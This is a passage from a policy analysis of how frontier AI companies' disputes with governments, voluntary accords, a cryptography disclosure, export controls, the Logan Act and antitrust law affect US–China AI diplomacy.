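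Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, but the courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The California judge thought he was punishing criticism, while the appeals court thought he was reacting to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear it because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

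### Independence and its price

A foreign government could reasonably conclude from the dispute that Anthropic is not an arm of the American state. The company defied an ultimatum from the head of the Pentagon, took him to court and won a ruling that the government had violated the constitution.

The lawsuit also gave outsiders better evidence about a company's military work than its published policies usually do. Shoker complained that even employees of frontier AI companies struggle to learn how the military uses their models. Anyone in Beijing can now read an account of which uses Anthropic's military terms allowed. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon disputed that account, although they were on opposite sides of the case.

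According to the account, Anthropic's rule on surveillance protected only Americans, and its terms allowed offensive cyber operations. The company also could not enforce its terms technically or see what the military asked Claude to do. Anthropic would therefore not know the answer if Chinese officials asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude to prepare an attack on their networks.

It is also unclear how much Anthropic's stand cost it. The company gave the courts evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars. But in April the appeals court noted signs that Anthropic had gained financially from refusing. Its order, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), cites a message in which Amodei told employees that the public saw them as heroes and that they had reached second place in the App Store. If the refusal also attracted customers, it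 is weaker evidence that Anthropic acted on principle.

Other AI companies could read the dispute as a warning. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, wrote that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

The warning probably matters more for diplomacy than the defiance does. Anthropic was resisting over the use of its own product, and it had considerable public sympathy and a constitutional right to criticise the government. A company that gave China a sensitive test result against Washington's wishes would have much less sympathy, and judges would be more likely to defer to the government's view of national security. The quarrel also did not separate Anthropic from the state for long. By April, the National Security Agency (NSA) was using the company's Mythos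 model, according to news reports that the California judge cited.

### The G7 meeting and the White House Accord

AI companies also take part in their governments' alliances. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies joined the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies, in Evian, France. The G7 Research Group says this was the first time AI executives had attended a G7 working session.

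Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026), based on participants' interviews and accounts, describes a meeting where leaders and executives agreed that the West should cooperate on the most capable models to keep China at bay. Victor Riparbelli, head of the British company Synthesia, said afterwards that the G7 and its allies had to "win in the AI race" and stop autocratic countries from leading it. Synthesia is not a frontier AI company, so his remark is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Anthropic wants. But a CNBC report, summarised in Nexta's article of the same title, says that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind used the meeting to call for an American-led coalition to shape AI rules.

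Altman proposed an international forum on standards for testing models. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was wary of this kind of plan. He told Politico that American companies tend to ask for trust while they set standards at home and then export them. If a French executive at a summit in France had that worry, Chinese officials who were not invited would probably share it.

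Three months later Amodei and Altman asked the Security Council, where China has a permanent seat, for common testing standards. They could have been sincere both times, since a person can want their own side to lead and still want its rivals to avoid accidents. But holding both aims makes it difficult to act as a go-between.

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI). Anthropic signed four days after losing to the same administration in the appeals court. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". *Which Tech Leaders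 Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legal obligations.

The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

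Audits could help a rival state if the companies published them, but the Accord is a promise to the American government. Other parts of that relationship are confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of policy organisations asked Trump in early September to publish his framework for reviewing frontier models, and objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Google, Microsoft and xAI have separately agreed to let the American government's AI centre test early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Chinese government therefore knows that the American government examines some models before release, but it doesn't know the results.

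### The cryptography disclosure

*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that while testing unreleased models, each company separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The finding mattered to every government, but the companies told the American government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods. They also said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were not affected.

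*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. On 2 December the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards.

Beijing could infer from this that the weaknesses are probably real. The British confirmation adds only a little, because Britain is a close ally and its experts learned of the finding from Washington. The NSA's advice is better evidence, because replacing cryptography on sensitive networks is expensive and a government would be unlikely to order it as a bluff. The two companies have also brought their own switch forward to the first half of 2027.

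Chinese officials could learn much less about what to do. China has its own national encryption algorithms, and its experts cannot tell whether these are among the weak ones. They also cannot tell how long American agencies have known about the weaknesses. The NSA both protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so Beijing would have to consider that the agency might use the weaknesses before China could repair them. This suspicion has a precedent. In 2014 the American standards agency withdrew a method of generating random numbers after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had put a back door in it.

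The companies had good reason to keep the methods secret, because criminals could have used them before banks and hospitals had time to change their systems. But the companies could have proved more without publishing them. Chinese cryptographers could generate a new pair of keys, send the companies the public key and ask them to work out the private one. If the attack is practical, a correct answer would prove that it works without revealing how. It would also confirm which algorithm is weak, so Washington might well forbid the demonstration.

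The disclosure was therefore a poor way to build trust between rivals, even if the companies handled it responsibly. China got a general warning at the same time as the public, while the American government had the details and an ally had a briefing. If the American government later told China which algorithms to replace, both countries' banks would be safer. The companies supplied the finding, but only the government is in a position to share those details with China.

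### Chinese companies and their government

A Chinese company that found the same weaknesses would probably also have to tell its government first. Chinese rules on software flaws, in force since September 2021, require a company to report flaws in its products to the industry ministry within two days. They also forbid it to give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. These rules are for products, so they may not cover a mathematical discovery, but secrecy laws probably would.

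That December, the ministry suspended its cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the American foundation that maintains the tool, as security researchers normally do. The penalty was much milder than the one Hegseth imposed on Anthropic, but Alibaba did not contest it in court.

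Other Chinese laws are vaguer. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep quiet about it. A 2023 revision extended the counter-espionage law to documents and data related to "national security and interests". An engineer in Beijing could not be sure it was legal to tell foreign experts that her company's model was good at breaking into power grids. She could probably discuss the general design of the test that showed this, particularly if her employer had already published it.

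The Chinese government also restricts travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information or be detained there. The Information reported soon afterwards that some DeepSeek employees had been told to hand over their passports. These reports relied on anonymous sources and may not describe current practice. If they are right, a DeepSeek engineer might be unable to attend a meeting in Geneva even if her company wanted to send her.

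American employees are not completely free either. Those with security clearances generally have to report foreign travel and some foreign contacts, and most companies have confidentiality agreements. The important difference is in the consequences for a company that publicly disagrees with its government. Amodei criticised the Pentagon, continued to run his company and won in one court. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020. Within two weeks the regulators stopped the stock-market listing of his payments company, Ant, and he then largely disappeared from public view for months.

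Chinese researchers still publish a great deal. In 2025 DeepSeek's scientists described their R1 model in *Nature* and included safety test results. Several Chinese executives have signed the international scientists' statements on red lines. Foreign governments can therefore learn about methods and general risks from Chinese companies. They should expect less candour about a dangerous ability that the Chinese government wants to keep secret. The same is increasingly true of American companies when their own government wants secrecy.

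### What export controls allow

American export rules cover information as well as goods. Telling a foreign visitor about a controlled technology can count as an export, even inside the United States. But the rules generally exempt information that a company makes public or presents at an open conference. OpenAI can therefore put a test score on its website, where Chinese officials can read it.

The main rules on unpublished information cover what someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item. They would rarely cover a failure rate or a general description of a test, but could easily cover a transcript in which a model correctly explained how to make a nerve agent. Separate rules cover military and nuclear secrets. A company therefore takes less legal risk by making a public speech than by answering detailed questions in a closed meeting, although the closed meeting would usually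 do more to build trust.

Joint testing is harder still, because the government has treated the use of a model as an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this surprised lawyers because the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

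The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not quickly block only foreigners, so it switched the models off for everyone. According to Digital Policy Alert, the department exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule for Mythos 5 on 26 June, and it ended the directive on 30 June. Until then, a Chinese or British scientist would have needed a licence to use either model.

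The department does not publish such letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department has used them fairly regularly for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, though never this broadly. If an American company declines a joint test, its Chinese counterparts may not know whether it is unwilling or has received a letter.

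Export restrictions also depend on who receives the technology. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, on its Entity List. American companies then needed a licence to send Zhipu almost any unpublished technology covered by US export rules, however ordinary. Zhipu was the most prominent Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments, so the listing obstructed technical exchanges with one of the more obvious partners.

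### Unauthorised diplomacy and agreements between competitors

The Logan Act forbids American citizens to negotiate with a foreign government without authorization if they intend to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States or to defeat US government measures. Congress passed it in 1799, after a Philadelphia doctor named George Logan went to Paris on his own initiative to try to prevent a war. The maximum prison sentence is three years. Prosecutors have brought two known cases, in 1803 and 1852, and neither led to a conviction.

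An engineer who explained a test result to Chinese officials would be unlikely to break this law, since she would be giving information rather than bargaining over a dispute. An executive who offered to slow his company's research if Beijing resisted American export controls would come much closer to breaking it, though he would probably not go to prison. The larger danger is political, because an angry administration could accuse him of disloyalty and cancel his company's contracts without proving a crime.

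Competition law restricts agreements between companies, whether or not a foreign government is involved. Rivals can usually share safety tests, reports of accidents and warnings about software flaws. They take more legal risk if they exchange prices, customer lists or release dates, or if they agree to delay products or limit how capable their models become. The common limits in OpenAI's perplexity proposal could create the same risk.

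Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an American engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had justified by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. AI companies would run less legal risk if each adopted a limit on its own, or if they jointly asked a government to impose one. A limit that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek negotiated privately would carry the most legal risk, although it might be the most useful to states worried about a race.

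Companies can reduce some of these risks by telling their governments about a meeting in advance. The Financial Times reported that the White House and the British and Chinese governments knew about the Geneva meetings in 2023. Advance notice would make a prosecution under the Logan Act even less likely, since officials who knew of a meeting and did not object could hardly call it a secret negotiation. It would also protect Chinese participants from some suspicion at home. But a government's knowledge of a meeting does not replace an export licence or exempt competitors from competition law. To run joint tests or agree on limits with its rivals, a company would need specific permission or a change in the law.

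Government approval also can't be relied on to last. American and Chinese weapons laboratories had government permission for their exchanges in the 1990s, but participants still came under suspicion when the politics changed. A company would be wise to get its permission in writing and keep a record of what its staff said. That record would help if Congress later accused the company of helping China, but Chinese participants might speak less freely if they knew that US officials could read it.
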